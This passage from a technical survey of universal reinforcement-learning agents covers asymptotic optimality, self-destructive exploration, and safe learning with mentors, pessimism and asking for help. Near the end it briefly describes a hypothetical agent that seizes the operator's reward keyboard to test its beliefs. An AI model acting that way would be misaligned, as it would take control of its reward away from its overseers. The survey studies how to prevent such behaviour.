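The guarantees under the revealing and observable conditions also assume a reset after every attempt. A lock that jams permanently after three failures is then harmless, because the next attempt starts with a working lock. Even-Dar and his colleagues don't assume resets, but they exclude the jammed lock by requiring a way back from every state. An agent that is never reset, in an environment with traps, can rely on neither assumption. Recoverability doesn't give a finite-time guarantee either, because it requires only that the loss from early mistakes eventually disappears and sets no time limit.

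Other environments have no finite description of the kind these methods need. If a lock computes a new code after each failure from the full record of presses, it may have no finite set of hidden states, finite list of tests or correct finite summary. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou's theorem still applies, but the permanent loss it allows may be as large as the loss from never opening the door.

For AIXI's full list of computable environments, as Lattimore and colleagues noted, no finite bound on the number of mistakes is possible.

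## 2019 to 2026: agents whose value converges with probability one

No agent has a finite limit on its mistakes in all computable environments. The strongest guarantee one can ask for across these environments is therefore strong asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent's value converges to the optimal value with probability one. Neither deterministic agents nor Thompson sampling achieves this.

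Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, but they left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Inq

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that an agent with a bounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They call their agent the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. At each step, Inq either takes the Bayes-optimal action or takes one step of an expedition, which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. It considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next step of each one with probability

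min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain },

where η is a positive constant. At any time there are at most m expeditions of length m to choose from, so together they have probability at most 1/(m(m + 1)). Over all lengths these limits add up to exactly one. Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action with whatever probability is left.

For the lock that is live with probability 0.2, one press has an expected gain of 0.12 bits. With η = 1, Inq therefore begins the one-step expedition with probability 0.12. Longer expeditions gain at least as much, but their probabilities are limited to 1/12 for two steps, 1/36 for three and 1/80 for four. Across expeditions of all lengths, Inq explores on its first step with probability 0.27. As Inq becomes more certain whether the lock is live, it has less to gain and explores less.

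Inq avoids the 2011 barrier because it draws again at every step and never commits to finishing an expedition. Take the example where "up" gives 1/2 and "down" gives 0, with a discount of 0.9. A deterministic agent that is about to choose "down" three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36, while the optimal value is 0.50. An agent that chooses "down" with probability 1 per cent at every step has a value of 0.495, even if it has just chosen "down" twice. If that probability shrinks to zero, so does the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value, even if the agent keeps trying "down" forever.

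The information gain also keeps Inq from stopping too early. In the list from Orseau's argument, action α gives 0 but may start to give 1 at some unknown step. After trying α at step 99 and getting 0, a Bayes-optimal agent with discount 0.9 never tries it again. If Inq gets the same result and has not tried α again by step 199, the probability that α has become good in the meantime is only 0.005, but a test still has an expected information gain of 0.045 bits, so Inq tries α with a probability of at least 4.5 per cent. This minimum rises towards 8 per cent if Inq keeps putting off the test, so with probability one it eventually tries α again.

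Because Inq doesn't commit to an expedition, it rarely completes a long one. For the 22-step path that may open later, the probability that 22 draws in a row select the same 22-step expedition is at most about 10⁻⁸⁹. Other expeditions can suggest the same steps, so the agent may reach the end sooner, but the proof doesn't rely on this.

### A finite amount to learn

The proof relies on the fact that total expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. Cohen and colleagues make this entropy finite for the list of all computable environments by changing the weight of an environment with a K-bit program from 2^(−K) to 2^(−K(1+ε)). With ε = 0.01, this change halves the weight one extra time for every 100 bits of program length.

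Suppose Inq gave some m-step expedition a probability of at least p infinitely often. Each time, the expected gain would be at least p/η, and Inq would complete the expedition with probability at least pᵐ. The total expected gain would then be infinite, which is impossible, so the probability of each expedition shrinks to zero. The total probability of exploring also shrinks to zero, because expeditions of M steps or more always have a combined probability of at most 1/M, and there are only finitely many shorter ones.

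An expedition's probability can shrink to zero only if its expected information gain does. Since an expedition is the most informative plan of its length, the expected information gain of every other plan of that length must also shrink to zero. The environments that still have substantial posterior probability therefore come to assign the same probabilities to the results of any such plan. The true environment is one of them, because with probability one its posterior probability stays above some positive number. So the mixture's predictions for the next m steps become correct for every course of action, including those the agent never takes. A Bayes-optimal agent is guaranteed only on-policy convergence, which covers just the actions it does take.

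Over the next m steps, the best policy in the mixture is then almost the best policy in the true environment. Inq follows that policy except when it explores, which it does less and less often. If those m steps hold nearly all the discount weight, Inq's value is close to the best possible.

This last step requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for each ε, some fixed number of steps holds all but ε of the remaining weight at every age. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) don't. The proof shows that predictions become correct for any fixed number of steps, but a growing horizon could extend beyond the steps that are predicted correctly. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

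A bounded horizon limits what the convergence theorem implies about regret. Leike and colleagues' theorem that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret applies only to recoverable environments, and under a constant discount even the three rooms in a row are not recoverable. Cohen and colleagues give no regret bound, although they hoped to find one for ergodic Markov decision processes.

### Self-AIXI

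Inq has to search through possible futures to plan its expeditions and its Bayes-optimal actions. Programs such as AlphaZero reduce this effort by training a policy to imitate the results of earlier searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) took this idea further with Self-AIXI, an agent that never searches for the best plan.

Self-AIXI has one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies, and it updates the policy mixture on its own past actions. At each step, it takes the action with the highest value, assuming that it will then behave as the policy mixture predicts. This improves slightly on the predicted behaviour, and the policy mixture then learns to predict the improved behaviour.

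Catt and colleagues compare Self-AIXI with AIXI rather than with the best policy for the true environment. Their main theorem is that the expected difference between the two agents' values, under the mixture over environments, shrinks to zero. In the room with 1,024 equally likely codes, a self-predicting agent with discount 0.99 could meet this standard without ever leaving its chair, because the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't leave either. Catt and colleagues chose this standard deliberately, since AIXI itself is neither strongly nor weakly optimal.

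The theorem requires two assumptions about the agent. The more technical one, "sensible off-policy", concerns how far the value of the agent's predicted behaviour falls short of the best value. On average, the shortfall after the action that makes it largest must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, where γ is the discount factor. The multiplier 1/γ is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9 and about 1.01 when γ is 0.99. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in unusual classes of environments.

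Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives the example "sink or swim". In a numerical version, an agent with discount 0.9 earns 0.5 per step on its island. If it jumps into the water, it earns nothing for one step. It can then swim to a better island and earn 1 per step forever, or sink and earn 0 forever. The agent knows all this and would certainly choose to swim. But it has never been in the water, and its model of itself gives sinking a probability of 1/2. Jumping therefore seems worth 0.45, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because its plan includes the choice to swim.

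After staying, the best value is 0.9 and the predicted behaviour is worth 0.5, a shortfall of 0.4. After jumping, the shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is 1.25 times as large, so the condition fails. If the agent expects to remain on the island for good unless it jumps now, the condition fails whenever staying looks better than jumping. This supports Wyeth's objection. He tried to replace the condition with an assumption that the agent is almost certain it will keep choosing the same way, but he has since marked his proof as broken.

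### The grain of truth and reflective oracles

The other assumption is that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies. Catt and colleagues gave no list for which this is true. Adding the policy afterwards isn't enough, because the agent's policy depends on the list and changes when the list gets longer.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had described this difficulty for games in 1993. If each player has a list of strategies its opponents might use, and plays the best response to its beliefs about them, then the lists must contain those best responses. This is the grain-of-truth condition for agents that predict each other or themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one list that meets the condition consists of strategies that cooperate until a certain step or until another player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is another strategy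 of the same kind.

Much larger lists run into a contradiction. If a program could always find out which of two buttons it was going to press, it could press the other one. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles to get around this. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program press left with probability above p?" It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

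Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself press left with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. Always answering yes would be false, because the program would never press left, and always answering no would be false, because it would always press left. The oracle must therefore answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then presses left with probability exactly 1/2, for which a random answer is allowed. For other programs, ten questions can determine a probability to within about 0.001, because each answer halves the range.

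*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* proves that the policies programs can carry out with a reflective oracle form a suitable list. The list contains every computable policy, the best responses to beliefs about the list, and, if the agent may break ties at random, Self-AIXI's policy. No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle, but for some of these oracles a program can produce answers that eventually settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when they have. All the agents and environments must use the same oracle. According to the paper, this requirement is hard to justify for separate agents but sensible for an agent that predicts itself.

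Meulemans and colleagues use a single mixture to predict the agent's actions and percepts together, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do. They prove that, given a grain of truth, such agents eventually play near-best responses to their own beliefs. Like convergence to AIXI, this is weaker than reaching the best value in the true environment, because the agents may be wrong about actions they don't take. Wyeth notes that, with a reflective oracle, using two separate mixtures instead of one joint mixture makes surprisingly little difference.

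### AIQI

In February 2026, Kim and Lee removed the model of the environment as well. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), is the first model-free agent proved to come within any chosen ε of optimal in general environments. It predicts only its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. For each available action, it predicts the return from taking that action and then carrying on as usual. With a fixed probability τ, it picks an action at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest average predicted return.

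The agent learns from past returns, but it knows a return only H steps after the action. Kim and Lee therefore use N separate predictors that take turns, with N at least H. With H = 3 and N = 4, one predictor handles steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. The return from step 4 depends on the rewards at steps 4, 5 and 6, so it is known before this predictor's next turn at step 8. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over rules for predicting returns. It rounds each return down to one of M levels.

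The proof that AIQI comes within ε of the best value begins with on-policy convergence, this time for returns, which means that the agent's predictions of returns become accurate for its own behaviour. At each step the agent acts at random with probability τ, so with A actions to choose from, it takes any given sequence of L actions with probability at least (τ/A)ᴸ. Errors about what follows that sequence can therefore be at most (A/τ)ᴸ times as large as the errors about the agent's behaviour as a whole. This factor is huge but constant, so as the overall errors shrink to zero, the errors for each sequence do too.

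AIQI's choices are therefore eventually almost the best possible, on the assumption that it will carry on as usual afterwards. To get from there to the best policy, let g be an upper limit on how much AIQI loses at any one step by not taking the best action under this assumption. Its total shortfall now is at most g plus γ times its expected shortfall one step later, after the action for which the best policy has the largest advantage over AIQI. Applying this L times gives

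shortfall ≤ γᴸ + g(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴸ⁻¹) ≤ γᴸ + g/(1 − γ).

In Kim and Lee's proof, the shortfall has five sources: prediction errors, rounding, rewards beyond H steps, random actions, and the term γᴸ. They choose the settings so that each source contributes at most ε/5. For ε = 0.1, this gives the following values.

| Setting | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| highest rate of random choices, τ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
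| steps in a return, H | 66 | 917 |
| fewest levels for rounding, M | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| fewest predictors, N | 104 | 1,307 |

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. With three actions and discount 0.9, the proof applies only once the error about the agent's own behaviour is below about 10⁻¹³⁶. In the room with the ten-press code, an agent with τ = 0.0001 that otherwise stayed in its chair would press a button about once in 15,000 steps. Sitting doesn't affect the lock, so ten such presses make up one attempt at the code, even with long gaps between them. The agent would need about 150 million steps on average to open the door.

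Unlike Inq, AIQI never explores less as it learns, so it keeps losing value to its random actions and only comes within ε of the best value. Even this requires some randomness, because Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem also rules out deterministic agents for every ε below 1/4. For future work, Kim and Lee suggest replacing random actions with knowledge-seeking exploration.

AIQI's grain-of-truth condition requires each predictor's list to contain the true probabilities of the agent's returns. These probabilities depend on the environment and on AIQI's policy, which itself depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle. Each list contains all the return predictors that a program with the oracle can calculate to any desired accuracy, and the environment must be calculable in the same way. AIQI's policy is then calculable too, as long as it may break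 ties at random, so each list contains the true return probabilities.

They apply the same proof to a version of Self-AIXI that acts at random with probability τ. This version comes within ε of the best value in the true environment without the "sensible off-policy" condition, but its own policy must still be on its list. In "sink or swim", this agent eventually jumps into the water by chance and then almost certainly swims.

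### Taking over from another agent

Hutter's self-optimising theorem covers a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from another policy. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI has no such guarantee, because it learns the returns that followed the other policy's choices.

In a small version of their counterexample, the agent presses buttons in rounds of two presses. Pressing left twice earns a reward of 1 at the end of the round, pressing left and then something else earns 0, and starting with any other button earns 0.3. The earlier agent often started with left, but then pressed it again only 15 per cent of the time. From the records of those rounds, AIQI learns that starting with left earns 0.15 on average and starting with another button earns 0.3, so it starts with another button when it takes over. An agent with a model of the environment would learn from the same records that pressing left twice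 earns 1.

This doesn't contradict AIQI's main theorem, which is about histories that AIQI itself produces. Kim and Lee also prove that any agent that comes within ε of the best value in every environment on a list eventually comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value in the mixture, measured on its own histories. This holds even though a Bayes-optimal agent acting from the start can remain far below the best value. After an agent such as Inq or AIQI has explored, the mixture reflects what it has found, so the Bayes-optimal policy from that point on is a good one.

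### Three agents compared

The table compares Inq and AIQI with Self-AIXI as Catt and colleagues first defined it.

| | Inq | Self-AIXI | AIQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | percepts | percepts and its own actions | its own returns |
| Explores | with a probability that fades as it learns | only as far as its value estimates favour it | at a constant random rate |
| Must have on its list | the true environment | the true environment and its own policy | the true probabilities of its returns under its own policy |
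| Other main assumptions | finite-entropy prior, bounded horizon | "sensible off-policy" | bounded horizon |
| Compared with | the best value in the true environment | AIXI's value in the mixture | the best value in the true environment |
| Guarantee | the gap shrinks to zero with probability one | the expected gap shrinks to zero | the gap eventually stays within about ε, with probability one |
| Computability | computable for finite lists, but not for all computable environments | can be approximated in the limit, with a suitable reflective oracle | can be approximated in the limit, with a suitable reflective oracle |

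Inq makes the weakest assumption about itself and has the strongest guarantee. No computable agent, even a randomising one, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so no program could match Inq. An environment that contains another Inq therefore need not be computable, and Inq's guarantee doesn't generally extend to it. AIQI's guarantee does extend to other AIQI agents if they share an oracle and each has a grain of truth. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability one, a group of such agents eventually reaches a state in which none can gain more than ε by changing its own policy.

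## 2019 to 2026: exploration that cannot be undone

The guarantees for Inq and AIQI are relative to the best value still available from the agent's current history. Every policy is equally good in hell, so an agent that enters hell on its first step meets these guarantees as fully as one that reaches heaven.

In 2020 Cohen, Catt and Hutter published *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that if an agent has repeated opportunities to destroy itself and explores enough to be asymptotically optimal, it will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability one.

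### An agent that tries everything

The theorem covers any event, meaning anything that is true or false of the agent's complete history. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a computable plan for k steps would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The situation can be as loosely defined as "the lamp is red", so no state or history has to recur.

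Suppose an agent is in a room with a chair that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, a lever that gives 0, and a lamp that keeps turning red. Pulling the lever three times in a row, starting when the lamp is red, destroys the agent with probability 1/10 and otherwise does nothing. The proof also requires the "No Heaven Assumption", that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1. The assumption holds here because the agent can never earn more than 0.5 per step.

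1. Suppose the agent pulls the lever under a red lamp only n times in its life. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the room until pull number n + 1, and gives a reward of 1 forever from that pull on. A program for ν only has to count pulls, so ν is computable.
2. The agent never makes that pull, so it receives the same percepts in ν as in the room, and its value settles at 0.5 or less. But whenever the lamp is red, pulling the lever has value 1 in ν. The agent then has a gap of about 0.5 at every red lamp, so it is not strongly optimal in ν. A strongly optimal agent must therefore pull the lever under a red lamp infinitely often.
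3. After each such pull, the agent is one pull short of two in a row. If it completed only n double pulls, an environment that rewards the next one would lead to the same contradiction. It therefore completes infinitely many double pulls and, by the same reasoning, infinitely many triple pulls.

The agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 44 triple pulls. The number of triple pulls has no limit, so the agent destroys itself with probability one, unless the lever first becomes inaccessible. The theorem includes no estimate of how long this takes.

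The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it covers only situations that recur on a lasting fraction of all steps. If the lamp turned red only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a weakly optimal agent could ignore the lever forever. This version covers BayesExp, and Thompson sampling if it is weakly optimal. According to the paper, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense even without the No Heaven Assumption. AIQI does too, because it never stops taking occasional random actions. With three actions and a random-action rate of 0.001, its chance of a triple pull at each red lamp is at least 1 in 27 billion.

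Cohen, Catt and Hutter leave "destroyed" undefined because their theorem holds for any definition. For example, an agent could count as destroyed once a particular person, shown its history, would say so with probability above 0.9. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They admit that this would be an odd description of a chess program, but argue that a real-world agent that cannot destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability, since even a pen gives a person the means to do so. The word still seems too strong for some cases that the theorem allows. If somebody bolts down the lever, the agent can no longer destroy itself, but it has lost nothing of value.

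### Declining the risk

The theorem depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, including ones whose laws change tomorrow. Someone certain that the laws of physics will stay the same doesn't need to test them every day. But this certainty doesn't help with ordinary doubts, such as whether an unfamiliar substance is medicine or poison.

Suppose a different lever leads to heaven with probability 0.01 and to hell otherwise, while the chair still gives 0.5 per step. A Bayes-optimal agent never pulls this lever, but a strongly optimal agent must eventually pull it to find out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior" in light of their theorem. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing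 a lot.

If declining to pull the lever is reasonable, Bayes optimality looks like the better standard. The reply in the paper's defense was that the agent's behavior then depends entirely on its prior. If the prior gives the lever a 0.6 chance of leading to heaven, the agent pulls it at once, even if the lever actually leads to hell.

An agent can have a guide and still be Bayes-optimal. The guide gives it evidence before it has to act alone and keeps it in places where mistakes do little lasting harm. The paper compares this to raising children: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the child is independent, it should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

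An agent can also take a middle course and explore only where it is unsure of the reward but confident that exploring will do no permanent harm. People do this when they try a new dish in a restaurant, not knowing whether they will like it but fairly sure that it isn't poisonous. The agent needs a good reason for that confidence, and it has to find one without trying the harmful actions.

### Three ways out

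*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) sorts the assumptions that theorists have used to avoid the heaven-and-hell problem into three groups. The table's last column adds what each requires in practice.

| Assumption | Forms it takes | What someone has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| every error is recoverable | regular resets, a way back from every state, or a standard that disregards past errors | an environment in which damage doesn't last, or a reason not to care about it |
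| the agent has enough prior knowledge | known safety rules, or a known safe policy combined with resets | the rules or the policy |
| the agent can get outside help | a mentor who advises or acts | a mentor worth trusting |

Asymptotic optimality and recoverability both belong in the first row. Plaut and colleagues consider everything in that row unsuitable when the stakes are high, because a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

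The second and third rows overlap, because a mentor is one way to give the agent prior knowledge. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that for any task people can do, the necessary knowledge already exists. That knowledge is often too complex and intuitive to write down as formal rules, so letting the agent ask may be easier.

In most of the work described below, the mentor acts in the agent's place. A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, but this requires more of the mentor. Someone who would never carry out a long, strange sequence of actions that ends in disaster may still fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins one.

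### A mentor who explores

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which resembles Inq but replaces expeditions with periods of deferring to a mentor. Each m-step period that could include the current step adds

(1/(m²(m + 1))) · min{1, (η/m) · expected information gain}

to the probability that the mentor chooses the next action. The gain includes what Mentee would learn about the mentor's habits as well as about the environment. When it doesn't defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

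Mentee has a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers shrinks to zero. It can eventually predict the results of following the mentor's policy correctly, and on-policy convergence makes its predictions about its own policy correct too. It always chooses the policy with the highest value in its mixture, and the mentor's policy is one of the options, so the true value of its policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. The proof requires a bounded horizon, and both the environment and the mentor's policy must be on the agent's lists. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may do better than the mentor.

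The paper tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell contained a source of reward with probability 0.2 and an inescapable trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps. All the agents used approximate planning and looked only six steps ahead, so the results are weak evidence about their ideal versions.

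Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it exploits its current beliefs, it may pull the lever without consulting the mentor if its prior gives the lever a 0.6 chance of leading to heaven, because pulling it is then the Bayes-optimal action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee may destroy itself this way.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this danger in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent selects candidate environments in order of posterior probability, from the highest down, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which inspired this one, uses the best case instead.

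Suppose the lever leads to heaven with probability 0.9 and to hell with probability 0.1. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls it. With β = 0.8, the heaven candidate alone covers the required fraction, so the pessimistic agent pulls it too. With β = 0.95, the agent must include both candidates. The worst value of pulling is now 0, so the agent stays in the chair.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers if the value of that mentor's policy in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount Z. Suppose Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the agent thinks the mentor would pull the lever with probability 1/2. To defer, the agent must draw an environment where the lever is good (probability 0.9), a mentor who would pull it (0.5), and a Z below 0.5 (0.25),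 so it defers about 11 per cent of the time. If every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent always defers.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of deferring shrinks to zero and that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Suppose a draw predicting that the mentor would do better never became improbable. The agent would then keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, and would learn to predict correctly what the mentor's policy achieves over the next k steps, for any k. The agent's worst-case calculation would also include any advantage within those steps, so the agent would already have acted to gain it. Any remaining advantage must therefore lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible.

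This comparison again starts from the agent's current history. If the agent falls into a trap, the mentor could do no better from there, so the result still formally holds. Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem, which Cohen and Hutter call "Probably Respecting Precedent".

Let E be some event that has never happened, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, both environments predict every percept equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always includes μ_E among its candidates. Any plan that would make E happen on the next step then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time without the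 mentor is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of that environment.

The argument resembles Leike and Hutter's argument about the dogmatic prior, in which copies of each environment punish disobedience forever. Those copies had to hold 99 per cent of the prior probability to control the agent. A pessimistic agent obeys even if the copies hold very little, provided that they are among the environments it considers. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, then β = 0.99999999 gives 99 per cent safety.

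The designers need a list of environments that includes μ_E, which the paper guarantees by including every environment within certain limits on computing time and memory. E must also be simple enough for a program within those limits to recognise. The designers don't need to describe E or even to have thought of it. However, the required β depends on E, so no single β below 1 covers every possible event.

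The theorem also applies to good events. If nobody has ever opened the door with the ten-press code, opening it is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves that to the mentor. If the mentor never finds the code, the agent probably won't either. This is a serious drawback in environments where the best policy involves doing something new.

The agent can still improve on a mentor who makes poor use of familiar options. In Cohen and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect larger improvements on human mentors, because people often fail to exploit patterns that their own experience makes 99 per cent certain. This argument is informal, and the coin example is their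 only proof that the agent can surpass a mentor.

Cohen and Hutter also describe an experiment we might not want an agent to run. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards at a keyboard. The agent may consider two explanations, that its rewards equal the numbers typed or that they equal the operator's satisfaction. A Bayes-optimal agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that includes both explanations judges this plan by the second, under which an unhappy operator means a low reward. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

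### Asking before the first mistake

In the heaven-and-hell problem, a single question to the right person is enough. Kosoy's agent asks it. Its advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run.
- The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some fixed ε.

Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It chooses among them by Thompson sampling and draws again after a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the agent checks whether, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor might take the same action in this state. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor.

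In the heaven-and-hell problem, the advisor takes β under one hypothesis and α under the other. Neither action is safe under both, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor's choice rules out one hypothesis, and the agent can act alone from then on. Thompson sampling without an advisor would choose between heaven and hell at random.

The bounds use geometric discounting with factor γ and measure regret as a fraction of the greatest possible value. For a fixed list of hypotheses, regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 therefore makes the regret bound ten times smaller and the number of delegations ten times larger. Kosoy compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start, so the full loss from entering a trap counts as regret.

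An agent that always delegated would avoid every trap but could still do badly. In a bandit, for example, every action is safe, so even an advisor who chooses at random can be sane. Kosoy's agent learns to do better than this advisor, whereas Mentee and the pessimistic agent are guaranteed only to match the mentor.

The result requires strong assumptions. The agent must see the state of a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states, its hypotheses must include the true environment, and the advisor must be sane under every hypothesis. The designer must set the algorithm in advance for a particular discount factor γ. The worst-case bound grows with the number of hypotheses N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, and with the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is uninformative unless 1 − γ is below 10⁻¹².

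In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the agent specify a policy and request a roll-out, a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. The agent can then learn about a trap without entering it. After T steps, the algorithm achieves what they call active regret of order √T and has requested only about log T steps of roll-outs. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 and 14 steps of roll-outs. The result covers a large class of "multi-chain" MDPs, in which the agent may become confined to one of several separate regions. The method requires a source of roll-outs, such as an accurate simulator, which is unavailable for many dangerous tasks.

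### Learning from similar situations

With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask about every one of them. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in the real world never meets exactly the same state twice. They allow infinitely many states, each described by n numbers, and replace repetition with an assumption that they call local generalisation. If the mentor chose some action in state s′, then using that action in state s instead of the mentor's own choice for s costs at most

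L · (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. The cost can be, for example, a higher probability of catastrophe. In their medical example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, if they are otherwise alike. If L is 0.5 per millimetre, treating one like the other adds at most 0.05 to the risk.

The proof starts with a simpler problem and proceeds in three steps, each turning the solution of one problem into a solution of the next. For example, suppose the state is one number between 0 and 1, L is 1, the agent has two actions, and it knows that the mentor follows one of 32 policies.

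If the mentor revealed the right action after every step, the agent could always follow the majority of the policies still on its list. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so the agent would make at most five mistakes. If it instead asks on only a random tenth of its steps and learns only from those, its expected number of mistakes is at most ten times that limit, or 50.

**From mistakes to catastrophes.** Some of these 50 mistakes might be fatal. Before acting, the agent therefore checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a state less than some distance ε away. If not, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. Local generalisation then limits the harm from each remaining mistake to at most Lε. This adds few questions, because only about 100 points between 0 and 1 can all be more than 0.01 apart.

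**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The agent's regret can come from choosing worse actions than the mentor in the same states, or from ending up in worse states. Each small departure from the mentor's behaviour slightly changes the probabilities of later states. If the departures add up to a risk of R, the agent's states are at most R worse at any step, so its regret over T steps is at most about R · T. The agent never uses its rewards to choose actions, so the bound on R holds for any definition of catastrophe, including the loss of access to any group of good states.

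With the settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend, the example gives the following upper limits.

| Steps | Random questions | Expected mistakes | Cost of each mistake | Total risk | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

As the planned lifetime grows, the agent makes more mistakes, but the total risk falls because the agent can be stricter about what counts as familiar.

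In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms. This is sublinear for every n, so the agent needs the mentor less and less often. But the growth rate approaches T as the number of dimensions increases.

| Dimensions n | Regret or questions for T = 10,000 | Share of all steps | Share for T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
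| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 6,600 | 66% | 43% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 1 per cent only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem is useful only if something first reduces the image to a few relevant numbers. Plaut and colleagues admit that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest giving the agent a set of past examples so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. Irreversibility doesn't seem to cause the slow rate, because in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko found a regret bound with the same exponent for infinitely many states while assuming that every error is recoverable.

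Regret is the difference between the agent's reward and what the mentor would have earned alone from the same starting state. An agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1. The mentor need not be optimal, but the theorem doesn't promise that the agent will outperform the mentor. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how far each new state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

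### Where the state is hidden

Kosoy's result, the roll-out algorithm and the theorem of Plaut and colleagues all require an observed state. In the room with the ten-press code and no display, an agent that treats its latest percept as the state would see no difference between any two points in the code, so the distance between them would be zero. If the mentor had made a press at one point, the agent would treat that press as familiar at every point. Using the whole history as the state would avoid this confusion, but someone would then have to define which histories are similar, and the number of dimensions would grow with every step.

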